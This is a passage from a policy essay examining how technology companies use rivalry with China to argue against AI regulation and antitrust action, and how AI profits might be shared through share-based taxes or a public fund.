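Companies have cited rivalry with China to oppose rules that might limit their power. Reporters photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 appearance before Congress, which included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that new competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials made a similar case in a letter. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations that such companies funded or were linked to.

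China's policy weakens this argument. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, said in 2019 that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up". In 2021, Chinese regulators stopped short of breaking up Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, but fined it about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

The same argument appeared in campaigns against state laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz then launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised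 more than $100 million to back candidates who supported the industry.

It is harder to show that these campaigns changed the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their use. A year later, he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, even though its supporters said it would help America beat China. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

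Companies have used the race more to ask for tax breaks than to fight new taxes. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and compared how much new electricity capacity China and the United States were building. Such a credit would move money from taxpayers to the owners of AI companies, though it might also bring construction work and cheaper AI.

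Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, wants tighter controls on chip exports. Each company's conclusion suits its business. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, warned Congress about Chinese military AI while his company was winning Pentagon contracts.

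The critics' side also has financial backing. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which has called for more regulation of AI.

No major proposal for sharing AI profits has become American law, and the race is only one possible reason. Congress has never passed a tax on personal wealth, and it rejected many plans to redistribute income long before anyone feared Chinese AI. The race has even helped to justify some public ownership. The Trump administration has taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in rare-earth mining companies, industries where it wants to depend less on foreign suppliers.

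### Rules that do cost speed

Companies can be right that a rule would slow them down even when they profit from opposing it. Breaking up a large developer could leave smaller firms that cannot afford the biggest data centres. Requiring consent for facial recognition reduces the data companies can use to train their systems. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants would use up much of an American lead of a few months if Chinese companies did not wait as well. Supporters of these rules have to argue that the benefits are worth the delay, or that China would slow down too.

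Measures that share profits need not slow development as much. A one-time tax paid in shares would take wealth from the current owners but leave the company with the same chips, staff and cash. It would slow development mainly if investors expected more such taxes, because they would then pay less for new shares. Investors' confidence matters because Anthropic and its founders raised more than $107 billion from them in November.

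Paying out the profits would have a more direct cost, since money spent on dividends cannot be spent on chips. Congress could avoid this by giving a public fund shares in the companies now and letting them reinvest their profits for some years. Americans would then have a legal claim instead of a promise, though a later Congress could still sell the shares or spend the money on something else.

A fund of this kind would also change how much Americans could lose if China took the lead. If the nurse in Ohio owned part of OpenAI and Anthropic, a Chinese lead could cost her money, so her enmity would rise and racing would look better to her. If the fund also held shares in Alibaba and other Chinese developers, she would lose less whichever country won, but both governments would have to allow those investments.
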